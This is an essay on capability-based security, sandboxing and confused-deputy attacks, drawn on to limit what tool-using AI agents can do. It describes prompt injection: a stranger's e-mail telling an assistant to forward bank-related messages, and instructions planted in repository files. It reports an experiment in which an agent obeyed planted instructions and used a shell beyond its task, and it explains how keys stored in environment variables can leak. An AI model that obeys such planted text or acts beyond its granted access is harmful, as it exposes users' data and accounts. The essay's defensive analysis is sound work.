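# Capability-based security and sandboxing as precedents for bounding what AI agents can do with tools

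## Programs, authority and the tool-using agent

Capability-based security limits a program by controlling which references it holds. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource, such as a file, and gives its holder the right to use it. A program without the capability cannot access the resource. In sandboxing, the operating system runs the program in a restricted environment where it can reach only certain files, networks and system services. Engineers have worked on such methods since the 1960s. The methods share the premise that the limits on a program should hold whatever code it contains.

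An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output by reading files, sending mail or running commands. Its developers cannot predict everything the model will propose, and strangers can write some of the text it reads. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to ask how much it could do if it behaved as badly as possible, which is the same question operating-system designers asked about borrowed programs.

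From here on, "capability" means a token of authority, and "ability" means what a model can do. Engineers commonly use "capability" for whatever a system can do, and this sense is even more common in discussions of AI. *What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017), an introduction for programmers, begins with a warning about the double meaning.

### The access matrix

Computers shared by many users made protection a practical problem. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the original motive as keeping one user's malice or error from harming the others, and observed that the same reasons apply with "program" in place of "user". This substitution treats a user and the program running on the user's behalf as separate parties, and the program may deserve less trust than the user.

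Lampson's model has a set of things that need protection, a set of parties that may have access to them, and a table that relates the two. He called the protected things objects and the parties domains; resources and subjects are now the more usual words. Each cell of the table, the access matrix, lists what one subject may do to one resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use an example with three users and three Unix files:

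| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Bob has nothing in the middle cell, so any attempt by Bob to read or write that file fails.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole matrix wastes space. A system can instead store the filled cells of each column with the file they describe, as an access control list. The list for /etc/motd is "Bob: read; Carol: read". Or it can store the filled cells of each row with the user, as a capability list. Alice's is "read /etc/passwd; write /u/markm/foo".

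Both kinds of list record the same facts, so it is tempting to treat the choice between them as bookkeeping. Miller and colleagues argue that it is more than that. A static table omits the rules by which cells change, including how one subject passes a right to another or takes it back. It also conceals a difference in what counts as a subject. An access control list must refer to its subjects by name, and somebody must keep those names up to date. This is tedious if subjects come and go every second, so designers settle on a few long-lived ones, in practice user accounts. Every program that Alice starts then acts under Alice's row. A capability list attaches to the running program itself, and two programs that Alice starts can hold quite different lists. (Phone operating systems, which often give each app an identity of its own, fall somewhere between.)

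Capabilities also differ from access control lists in how programs refer to files. With an access control list, a program gives the file's name as a string, and the system separately checks whether the account running the program may access the file. Anyone can write any string, so the name alone cannot grant access. A capability both identifies the file and grants access to it, so it must be impossible to forge.

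### Permission, authority and the least of it

A permission is a direct right to operate on a resource or, in the terms above, an entry in a cell. Authority covers everything a component can bring about, either directly or by asking other components to act. In an example Karp (2026) gave in a mailing-list discussion, a caller has permission to invoke a service, and if the service updates a database in response, the caller has authority to make that update. The caller may have this authority even if its row in the matrix has no entry for the database.

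Murray and Lowe, in *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, point out that conventional safety analyses find the permissions a subject can acquire but miss the indirect effects it can cause. The literature uses "authority" in different senses, and Miller and colleagues themselves use it for plain access, so readers of the sources must check which sense is meant.

Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises merely by running under some identity, without specifying which right it is using. The standard example is the Unix function `open()`, which a program calls with a file name and no credential. The call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Habitat Chronicles describes the consequence with a word processor. When a user clicks "Save", the operating system checks whether that user may write to the file, but it cannot check whether the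 user asked for this particular write. If the word processor instead tried to encrypt every document the user owns, each write would pass the same check.

The opposing rule is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that the rule leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unforeseen ways, and fewer to audit after a misuse. The principle of least authority extends the rule to indirect effects, so that a component gets only the authority its present task needs.

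In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that systems should deny access by default and grant it only where someone has justified it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. They offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, at a time when, by their own account, nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

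Ambient authority conflicts with the principle of least authority, because a program that runs with all the rights of an account has them whether its task is to rename one file or to reorganise the whole disk.

### The component that does the checking

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door and a guard. Anderson (1972) had already set out the requirements for such a guard in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force. The report calls it a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised kinds of access. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every access, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

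A simple guard shows why all three are needed. Suppose the processor stores the lowest memory address the running program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The hardware checks each memory reference against these two numbers and refuses any outside that range. This protects nothing if the program can change the numbers, so the hardware allows only a supervisor program running in a privileged state to change them. The supervisor is therefore part of the guard.

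Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell machine of this type, the HIS 635 with its supervisor GCOS III. The hardware confined user programs to their own memory. But a program had to call the supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check did not apply to every access. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

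The supervisor in that example belongs to the trusted computing base, which NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, responsible for enforcing a security policy. In practice, the TCB is everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold, including components their designers did not think of as security components.

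### One tool call, step by step

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, which receives its proposed tool calls and executes them, is the harness. Details vary between products, but a call to read one e-mail goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. It passes this text to the model.
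2. The model generates a continuation. Part of it, in an agreed format, proposes a call: the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance "read message" and the number 4,981.
3. The harness parses the proposal. It may compare the call with a policy at this point, or ask the user to approve it. Some harnesses do neither.
4. The harness sends a request to the mail server and attaches a credential, typically an access token that the user or an administrator supplied when setting up the assistant.
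5. The mail server checks that the token covers the account and returns the message.
6. The harness adds the message, as text, to what the model has already received, and runs the model again on the whole. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call.

The credential in step 4 carries the permission in this loop, and the model has none of its own. The model supplies a designation, the number 4,981, and the harness supplies the right to act on it. The designation and the right reach the mail server separately, as they do when a program passes a file name to `open()`. The authority is ambient because the model's proposal does not specify which right it relies on.

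Yet the model has a great deal of authority in the wider sense, since it can bring about whatever the harness will execute on its proposal, and whatever follows. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a development agent that runs in a restricted container but can start an automated build-and-deployment job, which runs elsewhere with production credentials. The agent has permission to start a job, but its authority may extend to changing a live service, which a list of what the container can reach would not show.

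The model can sometimes reach the credential itself. Coding agents often have a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, and Goel describes deployments that keep the keys in environment variables, which are named values that every command started in that environment can read. A single command can then print a key into the text returned to the model, or send it to an outside address.

Step 6 creates the other difficulty because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content of a stranger's e-mail all reach the model as text. Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker can do this with a sentence in a document the agent is likely to open, without an account on the system or a flaw in its software.

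Goel tried this on a small scale, with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and five tools, including one for shell commands and one for web requests. Without defences, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine runs out of ten. In another scenario, with no attacker involved, it used the shell in four runs out of ten although the task only required reading and writing files. In two further scenarios, where untrusted commands or scripts could access secrets, unsafe behaviour occurred in every run. Simple countermeasures, such as filtering the files or clearing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced the unsafe outcomes. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate while all the underlying software works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave, because it used one model, ten runs per scenario and scenarios designed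 to display the risks.

Whether the model is part of the trusted computing base depends on what enforces the boundary. If the harness and the mail server refuse everything outside the task, the boundary does not depend on the model's judgement. If the only safeguard is that the model usually declines bad instructions, the model is part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can currently analyse a large language model as completely as Anderson required for a reference monitor.

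### The mail assistant

For example, a user has a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 20 of which arrived today, including one from a supplier. The user asks an AI assistant to summarise today's messages and reply to the supplier. We assume the reply needs nothing from older messages. During set-up, the user gave the harness a token that permits reading, deleting and sending for the entire account.

| | What the task needs | What the token permits |
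|---|---|---|
| Messages to read | 20 | 5,000 |
| Messages to delete | 0 | 5,000 |
| Messages to send | 1 | any number the provider allows |
| Addresses to write to | 1 | any |

The assistant can read 4,980 messages unrelated to the request, or 99.6 per cent of the mailbox. If reading and deleting are counted separately, the token grants 10,000 permissions over stored messages, and the task uses 20 of them. The mail server's access matrix has no separate row for the assistant, which acts under the user's row.

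Its authority is larger than the table shows. Many online services reset a forgotten password by e-mailing a link, so a component that can read new mail can often take over the user's accounts elsewhere. If the supplier ships goods in response to an e-mailed order, permission to send mail includes authority to buy things.

Now suppose another of the 20 messages comes from a stranger and contains a sentence telling any assistant that reads it to forward every message mentioning a bank account to a given address. The assistant has to read this sentence because its task is to read today's mail. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, the harness will search 5,000 messages and forward what it finds, and each request will pass the mail server's check. If the token had covered only today's 20 messages and a single reply to the supplier's address, the injected sentence could at worst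 have spoiled that reply or leaked the contents of the other 19 messages to the supplier.

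## How object capabilities carry, narrow and revoke authority

The word "capability" dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT published a design for a supervisor, the core of an operating system for several simultaneous users. Levy (1984) describes the design in *Early Capability Architectures*. Every process has a pointer to its capability list, or C-list, but never handles the entries directly. To use an object, the process gives the supervisor a position in the list, say entry 3, and the supervisor looks up which object the entry refers to and whether it permits the operation.

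A process could create a subordinate process, which started with an empty C-list. The parent could grant the child only what it had itself, by copying entries from its own list into the child's, with reduced rights if it chose. It could later delete those entries from the child's list. A process could also offer procedures for others to call, and these ran with their creator's C-list. The caller could pass a single capability to the procedure, but otherwise neither side could reach the other's objects.

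A process could ask the supervisor for a capability to another user's root directory and then take any entry the owner had marked as free, even if nobody who already had access had passed it on. This operation fitted badly with the others, and the object-capability model, which grew out of this design, rules it out.

### How a component obtains a reference

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro restate the 1966 design as a set of components that send each other messages. A component can affect another only by sending it a message, and only if it holds a reference to it. Some references exist when the system starts. When a component creates another, the creator receives the only reference to the new component and supplies the new component's initial references from its own. Otherwise, a component can gain references only through messages it receives.

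By custom, the components in the standard example have the names Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice holds references to Bob and to Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol:

```
before:   Alice → Bob     Alice → Carol
after:    Alice → Bob     Alice → Carol     Bob → Carol
```

Alice could pass Bob a reference to Carol only because she already held references to both of them.

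No transfer can connect two unconnected parts of a system. Suppose a system has two parts, with no chain of references between them in either direction. A new component starts out connected only to its creator and to things its creator could already reach, so it belongs to the creator's part. When Alice introduces Bob to Carol, Bob gains a reference to Carol, but Alice already had references to both, so all three were already in the same part. No single step adds a reference between the parts, so no sequence of steps does, whatever code the components run. Miller and Shapiro describe this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". To keep Carol from Bob, it is enough to ensure that nothing with a path to Carol also has a path to Bob.

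The argument covers only references and the messages sent along them. If two components both have a network connection, they can communicate outside the system. The argument also doesn't cover plain data. In Miller and Shapiro's model, any component that can work out a number has that number, even if it is somebody's private key. The rule therefore doesn't protect a file that opens to anyone who knows a password.

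Ordinary Unix commands show the difference between passing names and passing references. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names as strings and has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to the open files. `cat` needs no other authority to copy the file, but Unix still gives it all of the user's authority.

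### Narrowing a reference

A capability permits everything that the object behind it will do, with no conditions and no expiry date. To give away less, a component passes a reference to a different object that does less. For a read-only file this is a small object, often called a facet, that holds the real file and answers only requests to read. The CAP computer at Cambridge had a machine instruction for the simplest cases. It took a capability for a segment of memory and produced one for a part of that segment, or one that allowed reading where the original allowed reading and writing. (Macaroons, a kind of web token, let a holder narrow a token by adding conditions to it.)

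Attenuating a capability is not enough if its holder can use it to obtain stronger ones. KeyKOS, a commercial capability system of the 1980s, stored its capabilities, which it called keys, in nodes of 16 slots, and nodes could contain keys to further nodes. In *Security in KeyKOS*, Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues explain why an ordinary read-only key to a node was too strong. Its holder could not alter that node, but could fetch a full key to another node from one of its slots and alter that one. The designers therefore added the sense key, which returns only the weakest version of any key it fetches. A read-only key to a page comes back unchanged, while a full key to a node comes back as another sense key, so access remains read-only at every level below.

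### Taking access back

Once Bob holds a reference, nobody else can take it from him. If Alice may later want to end his access to Carol, she has to prepare before granting it. She creates two objects, F and R, then gives F to Bob and keeps R. F passes every message it receives through R to Carol, so Bob can use F as if it were Carol. When Alice tells R to stop forwarding, R drops its reference to Carol, and messages sent to F no longer reach her. If Bob has passed F to another component, that component loses access at the same time.

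Miller and colleagues credit the method to David Redell's 1974 thesis. In E, a programming language built on the object-capability rules, the pair takes fewer than twenty lines of code, and the same code works for any Carol because it forwards messages without interpreting them. Forwarding adds some time to each call, which KeyKOS and its successor EROS reduced by caching the result.

The simple pair is weak because Alice has to assume that Carol will not give her clients a direct reference to herself, which Miller and Shapiro mention only in a footnote. References to other objects can also let Bob bypass F. Suppose Carol is a folder, and Bob asks it through F for one of its files. If the reply contains an ordinary reference to the file, Bob can keep using the file after Alice shuts down F. Rajunas and colleagues state the general rule for KeyKOS: where two sides may exchange keys, an intermediate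 object cannot by itself guarantee that the connection can be severed.

A membrane closes this gap. It is a forwarder that inspects each message for references and replaces each one with a new forwarder tied to the same switch. When the folder returns a file, Bob receives a forwarder to the file. When Bob passes the folder one of his own objects, the folder receives a forwarder to that object. One command can then cut off every reference that either side has obtained from the other. The membrane cannot retrieve file contents that Bob has already copied, because they are data rather than references.

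### Three objections and the replies

By 2003, researchers had published several arguments that capability systems could not do some of this. Miller and colleagues disputed three of them in *Capability Myths Demolished*.

Chander, Dean and Mitchell argued in 2001 that unforgeable references make delegation trivial and revocation infeasible. Miller and colleagues reply that Alice can give Bob a forwarder, F, which passes his messages to Carol until Alice disables it. They concede that Alice never revokes a capability, since Bob keeps F for good, but she does revoke the access to Carol that F provided. An analysis that counts only permissions will miss this, because Bob never held a permission to access Carol directly.

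Forwarders also make it harder for auditors to find out who has access to an object. In 1984, Karger and Herbert wanted to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of who holds a direct reference to Carol would include Alice's forwarder but omit Bob. Miller and Shapiro rightly describe this as a failure of permission-only analysis, but an officer investigating an incident still has to find out what each forwarder does. The KeyKOS designers planned a database that would record all connections and their history, but in 1986 they had only a prototype.

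Another objection was that access control lists and capabilities are formally equivalent, since both record the same matrix. Miller and colleagues add a further difference to those described in the previous section: whoever may edit an access control list can usually edit all of it, whereas a component in a capability system manages only the references it holds. The only difference they call impossible to overcome is that, under access control lists, a file's name can never carry the right to use the file. The others come from how people have built access control lists, and a designer could in principle build them differently.

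The objection about confinement matters most for untrusted programs. Paul Karger wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems have "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten gave a reason in a 1997 paper on Java security. Two programs that can exchange references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement. Every program that receives a capability must therefore be trustworthy, and there is no limit to the number of such programs when code arrives over a network.

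Much of this went back to an attack that Earl Boebert described in 1984. A system has two secrecy levels, low and high. Programs may read from their own level or below and write to their own level or above, to keep secrets from flowing down. A low-level program has a capability to write to a low memory segment, and it stores that capability in the segment itself. A high-level program may read the segment, so it can pick up the capability and use it to copy secrets down to the low level.

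Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the system Boebert described, in which a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. Most capability systems separate capabilities from data. If the right to read data from the low segment does not include the right to read capabilities from it, the high-level program cannot obtain the stored capability, and the attack fails at the second step. They reply to Wallach and colleagues that two programs can exchange references only if something connects them, and a designer can choose not to connect them. They also point out that Karger's own thesis describes how KeyKOS achieved confinement.

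The reply succeeds on the general question, because a working system disproves a claim of impossibility. But Boebert's result still holds wherever a capability is just a string of bits that a program can read and copy. Some systems use such strings, known as password capabilities, and their designers have had to add further protection. Access tokens and secret web links are strings of the same sort. Because a language model reads and writes text, an agent that can see its own token can send it anywhere it can send text.

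### Testing a program before it runs

In Lampson's confinement problem of 1973, a customer wants to use a program without letting its author see the customer's data. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer one does not trust. The sums may be wrong, but the buyer can see that no wires come out of the box. References correspond to those wires in a capability system, because a program can send data out only through the references it holds.

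KeyKOS put this into practice with an object called a factory. A programmer installs a program's code in a factory, along with any keys the program needs at the start, and hands out a key to the factory while keeping the code private. Before using the factory, a customer has a trusted factory of their own check only the keys inside it. Keys that permit only reading are harmless, as are certain basic keys that give no outside access. Any other key to something outside is a "hole". In an example from *Security in KeyKOS*, a factory contains a key to its author's storage. Programs from that factory could save copies of the customer's data there, so the factory fails the check. If a factory passes, the customer supplies storage and processor time, and the factory builds a copy of the program that only the customer controls.

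The customer may also tolerate particular holes. *Computer security system*, a patent on the factory, describes the test as checking for keys that grant more than read access and are not in a predefined set.

EROS has a similar object, the constructor. Shapiro (2005), the chief designer of EROS, explained on a developers' mailing list that a new process there inherits nothing by default, whereas a new Unix process normally starts with a copy of its parent's open files and runs under the same account. The EROS process gets its capabilities either from the program that requested it or from the constructor, which tests the ones it would supply. Shapiro describes the test in another message to the list, *Re: setuid vs. EROS constructor* (2005). The constructor does not certify the new program as confined if any operation on those capabilities, directly or through a chain of others, could ever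 give the program the authority to write to something outside.

The test rejects a program that holds a dangerous capability even if the program would never use it, because, Shapiro writes, there is in general no technology for checking what a program will refrain from doing. The test examines a short list of references and ignores the program's instructions, so it gives the same result for a calculator and an arbitrarily intelligent program if both hold the same references. This makes it useful for code nobody understands.

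The guarantee depends on the customer starting a fresh copy. If the author instead offers access to a copy that is already running, the customer cannot learn what else that copy is connected to, and Miller and Shapiro do not claim to confine it. A company that sends its documents to a language model on the vendor's servers is in this position. The guarantee also covers only the channels the system intends to provide. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledged that programs on KeyKOS could still signal to one another through timing.

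### When the spread of rights can be computed

Someone setting up a system would want to know in advance whether a program could ever acquire a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in 1976 for access matrices in general. In their model, a system has a fixed set of commands, each of which checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes subjects and objects. They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system. The matrix can imitate the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with commands chosen so that the right appears in a new cell exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that answered the question for every system could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

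The theorem says that rules can be invented for which the question is undecidable. Miller and Shapiro call this "depressingly easy", but complain that people often misread the theorem as saying that nobody can ever compute the answer. For other rules, the question can be answered efficiently. In the take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder analysed in 1977, rights form a graph with an arrow from each holder to the thing the right concerns. A component with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other has. A component with the "grant" right over another can give the other any right it holds itself. If every component can act, a right can spread from one to another exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows joins them, regardless of which way the arrows point. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

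Safety thus depends on the rules for transferring rights, and a designer can choose rules simple enough to analyse. Object-capability rules can be checked in the same way, because a component can never obtain a reference to an object if no path in the graph connects the two.

A check of this kind assumes that every component will do whatever its references allow, so its answer is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". In an example from Miller and Shapiro, a program called Cassie lets a low-level component send numbers to a high-level one through an object that accepts only integers and passes them in one direction. The object connects the two components on the graph, so the check answers that it might pass capabilities in either direction, even though its few lines of code show that it will not.

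In an agent, the two kinds of analysis apply to different parts. Reading a language model's code can't establish which actions it will never propose, so it is safest to assume it will propose any action its references allow. Engineers can read the code of the forwarders and facets around it, which are ordinary short programs.

### Kernel, language and hardware

All of this requires that no program can make up a reference, and engineers have enforced that at three levels.

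| Form | Example | What prevents forgery | Smallest unit it can confine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | KeyKOS, EROS | The kernel stores capabilities apart from data | A process |
| Programming language | E | The language has no operation that turns data into a reference | An object |
| Hardware | CHERI | The processor tags the capabilities in memory | A component inside a process |

The kernel form works for programs in any language, including machine code from a stranger. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, report that KeyKOS had been running commercial applications since 1983, and that its kernel, rewritten by the early 1990s, had about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 of assembly code. The trusted computing base was larger than the kernel. In the 1986 version another 25,000 lines, which allocated storage, built factories and checked who was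 logging in, had to be correct as well. (The developers of seL4, a more recent capability kernel, have proved properties of its code mathematically.)

A language can protect much smaller pieces of a program, since each object has its own references and passing one takes no more work than an ordinary call. But the compiler or runtime becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the language must leave out some convenient features. C++ is unsuitable because a program can turn an integer into a pointer. Java also falls short, because any part of a program can read and write certain global variables, which lets components communicate in ways the reference graph doesn't show. Researchers have made subsets of Java without such features.

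Hardware support for capabilities is nearly as old as the idea itself. In 1967 a group at the University of Chicago began building a machine with separate registers for capabilities and data, but never finished it. CHERI, a project of SRI International and the University of Cambridge, takes up the approach for modern processors. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010), written when the work had just begun, describes a plan to add capability registers, instructions that use them, and memory tags that distinguish a genuine capability from data that looks like one.

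CHERI's designers acknowledge that capabilities had seen relatively little use in general-purpose computing, and they designed CHERI so that adopters need not rewrite everything. In its pure mode, a program can reach only the memory its capabilities cover. In hybrid mode, old code keeps its normal access to the whole address space of its process, and only newly compiled parts use capabilities. A browser's script interpreter could run under tight limits while most of the browser stayed unchanged, but security would still depend on the old code working correctly. Capsicum, which adds a capability mode to the FreeBSD operating system, had already combined capabilities with conventional access in software.

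### The mail assistant with 21 references

The assistant in the previous section had to summarise the 20 messages that arrived today and answer one of them, from a supplier. Its harness held a token for all 5,000 messages. We can rebuild the harness without changing the mail server. The harness keeps the token and creates 20 facets, each of which can only use it to read one particular message. It also creates an object that sends a single message to the supplier's address and then stops working. KeyKOS had a precedent for this single-use object. When one program called another, the kernel gave the called program a "resume key" for its reply, and using the key once invalidated every copy.

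The harness puts the 21 references in a numbered table, its version of a C-list, and shows the model only the numbers. If the model proposes to read message 4,981, the proposal fails because the table has no such entry, and the harness does not need a policy to flag it as suspicious. The references never appear as text, so the model cannot leak one and an e-mail cannot supply one.

The facets must be read-only, and so must any reference obtained through them, as with a sense key. If a message had an operation that returned the rest of its conversation as ordinary references, the assistant could follow those references back into the archive.

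The other 4,980 messages are now out of reach, as are deletion and every address but the supplier's. Even if the model follows the stranger's planted sentence to the letter, the harness cannot carry out a search of the mailbox. The assistant can still do a fair amount of harm:

- It can copy anything from the 20 messages into its reply, including a password-reset link or a confidential figure from another customer.
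- It can commit the user to something, for instance by accepting a higher price or ordering goods.
- It can use up its one message on nonsense, so that the real answer never goes out.
- It can give the user a false summary, leave out an urgent message, or recommend a link that the stranger supplied.
- It can run for hours at the user's expense, unless the harness also limits computing time. KeyKOS did this with a further kind of key, called a meter.

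The false summary can cause harm through the user, who still has full authority over the mailbox. A user who believes the summary may delete or forward something that the assistant could not.

More careful wiring removes some of these. The harness could run the model twice, with separate tables and no shared text. One run receives the 20 read-only references and writes the summary, which goes only to the user. The other receives the supplier's message and the reply reference. Nothing in the other 19 messages can then reach the supplier, and the stranger's sentence never reaches the run that can send mail. The supplier's own message does reach that run, and if it contains a planted instruction to accept a higher price, the references permit the model to comply.

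## Confused deputies and which of them capabilities prevent

The stranger's planted sentence is dangerous because the mail assistant acts on it with the user's authority. Programs had this problem long before language models. Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes how a compiler wiped out a company's billing records. He calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details.

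### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare sold time on shared computers. In about 1977 it had an operating system that protected files much as Unix does, and a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The loss came about in four steps:

1. Any user could run the compiler and give it the name of a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file in its own directory, (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
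3. The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the billing information.
4. A user who had come to know this name gave it to the compiler as the name of the debugging file. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for output. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

According to Hardy, the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, a change unrelated to debugging. To notice this, somebody would have had to examine every situation where the compiler wrote a file.

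The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output. But it opened both files by name and had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each.

### Checking names and switching hats

Hardy considers several ways the compiler could check the file name, but none determines whether this user may write to this file. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because that directory did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users may have the right to write there. If it refuses only (SYSX)BILL, the other sensitive files, including the statistics file, remain exposed, and somebody has to revise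 the compiler whenever a new one appears.

Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file. The compiler could ask for the debugging file on the user's authority alone, so a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The call also did not cover programs' authority over things other than files. Extending it required changes in many parts of the system.

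Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file kept getting more complicated. Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, and working programs broke whenever a restriction was added. When Hardy last wrote the conditions down, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### Passing the file instead of its name

In a capability system, the staff install the compiler and give it a capability to the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, so it doesn't need file names. The user can't direct the output to (SYSX)BILL or the statistics file, because the user has never held a capability to either.

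UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give the Unix version of this, in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler, as the shell does for `cat`.

Hardy's colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but he reports that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He worked for Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, so this is a vendor's account. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Most agents are in that position, because their harnesses call services that still rely on account-wide tokens.

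### The browser as deputy

Cross-site request forgery is the web's version of the compiler story. When a user logs in to a bank's website, the bank gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser attaches it to later requests to the bank. If the user opens an attacker's page while still logged in, that page can make the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. If the browser attaches the cookie, the request looks like it came from the customer.

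The attacker never sees the cookie and doesn't need to, because the attacker's page designates the action and the browser supplies the user's authority. The compiler likewise applied its own licence to a file name that came from someone else.

A common defence works rather like a capability. The bank puts a random, unguessable value in each form it sends to the user and rejects any transfer request without it. The attacker's page can specify the transfer but can't include the value, because browsers stop one site from reading another's pages. Browsers can also withhold a cookie from requests that another site started. This is closer to switching hats, since the browser has to work out who it is acting for.

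### A test for confused deputies

Hardy's solution works so neatly that later writers claimed capabilities prevent confused-deputy attacks in general. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, put the claim to a mathematical test. They defined a very small programming language in which several parties run commands one after another. Each memory location has an owner, and the parties have ranks. A party may write to a location only if it ranks at least as high as the owner. (The ranking is a lattice, so some pairs of parties may be unranked relative to each other.)

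The language has two semantics, or sets of rules for running a program. The access-control semantics checks the policy whenever a party tries to write. The capability semantics checks every value a party computes, and halts the program if the value is a write reference that the party may not use. A party therefore never holds a write reference without the right to use it. Actual capability systems don't check every value, so the capability semantics is an idealisation.

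For example, a party might store a write reference to a forbidden location. The access-control semantics permits this because nobody has written to that location, whereas the capability semantics halts the program. Rajani and colleagues prove that the access-control semantics allows everything the capability semantics allows, and more, and that neither lets a party write to a location above its rank. The two differ in what an attacker can get a higher-ranking party to write.

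To define freedom from such attacks, the paper takes a program with one gap, into which an attacker may insert any code, and a set of locations the attacker would like to change. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every insertion that lets it finish and every target location, at least one of these conditions holds:

- **No control.** The target ends up with the same value whatever the attacker inserts, so there has been no attack.
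- **Direct write.** The attacker could have produced the same value by running code alone, on the attacker's own authority, so there was no need for a deputy.

In symbols, write `final(r, a)` for the value in location `r` after the program has run with the attacker's code `a`, and `alone(r, a)` for its value after `a` has run by itself:

```
for every a and every target r, either
    for every b:    final(r, b) = final(r, a)
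or
    for some c:     alone(r, c) = final(r, a)
```

A simplified version of Hardy's compiler fails this test under access control, because the attacker supplies a write reference to a protected file and the compiler writes to it. The compiler passes under the capability semantics, because the attacker can supply only references that the attacker is allowed to use, so the direct-write condition holds.

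### Attacks that name nothing

Three other programs fail the test even under the capability semantics. In each, the deputy can already write to a protected location that the attacker can't.

In one case, the deputy copies a number into the protected location from a place where the attacker can write, so the attacker chooses which number ends up in the protected location. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, where text that someone submits to a website alters a command the web server sends to its database.

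In another program, the deputy reads a true-or-false value that the attacker can set, then writes 41 or 42 depending on that value. Both numbers are in the deputy's own code, so it copies nothing from the attacker, but the attacker still decides which one it writes.

In the last program, a memory location already contains a write reference to the protected location when the program starts. The deputy fetches this reference and uses it to write a number the attacker chose. The attacker has no right to use the reference and never handles it.

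The paper calls designation explicit when the attacker passes the deputy the reference to the target, as in the compiler case, and implicit when the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what the deputy writes. Capabilities prevent attacks that depend on explicit designation, but not all attacks that depend on implicit designation.

Hardy arguably used "confused deputy" in a narrower sense that excludes a program copying a bad number. His compiler used its licence for a purpose the licence was never meant to serve, whereas the copying program makes the write its author intended but trusts its input too much. By that definition, capabilities do what their advocates claimed, and the other attacks are failures to validate input. The choice of definition matters little to the owner of the protected location, because its contents now depend on someone with no right to change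 them.

Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the code of the higher-ranking parties nor the initial memory contains a write reference to a protected target. The attacker can't pass such a reference either, so the deputy never obtains one. But without such references, the deputy can't do the privileged work for which it exists, and Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

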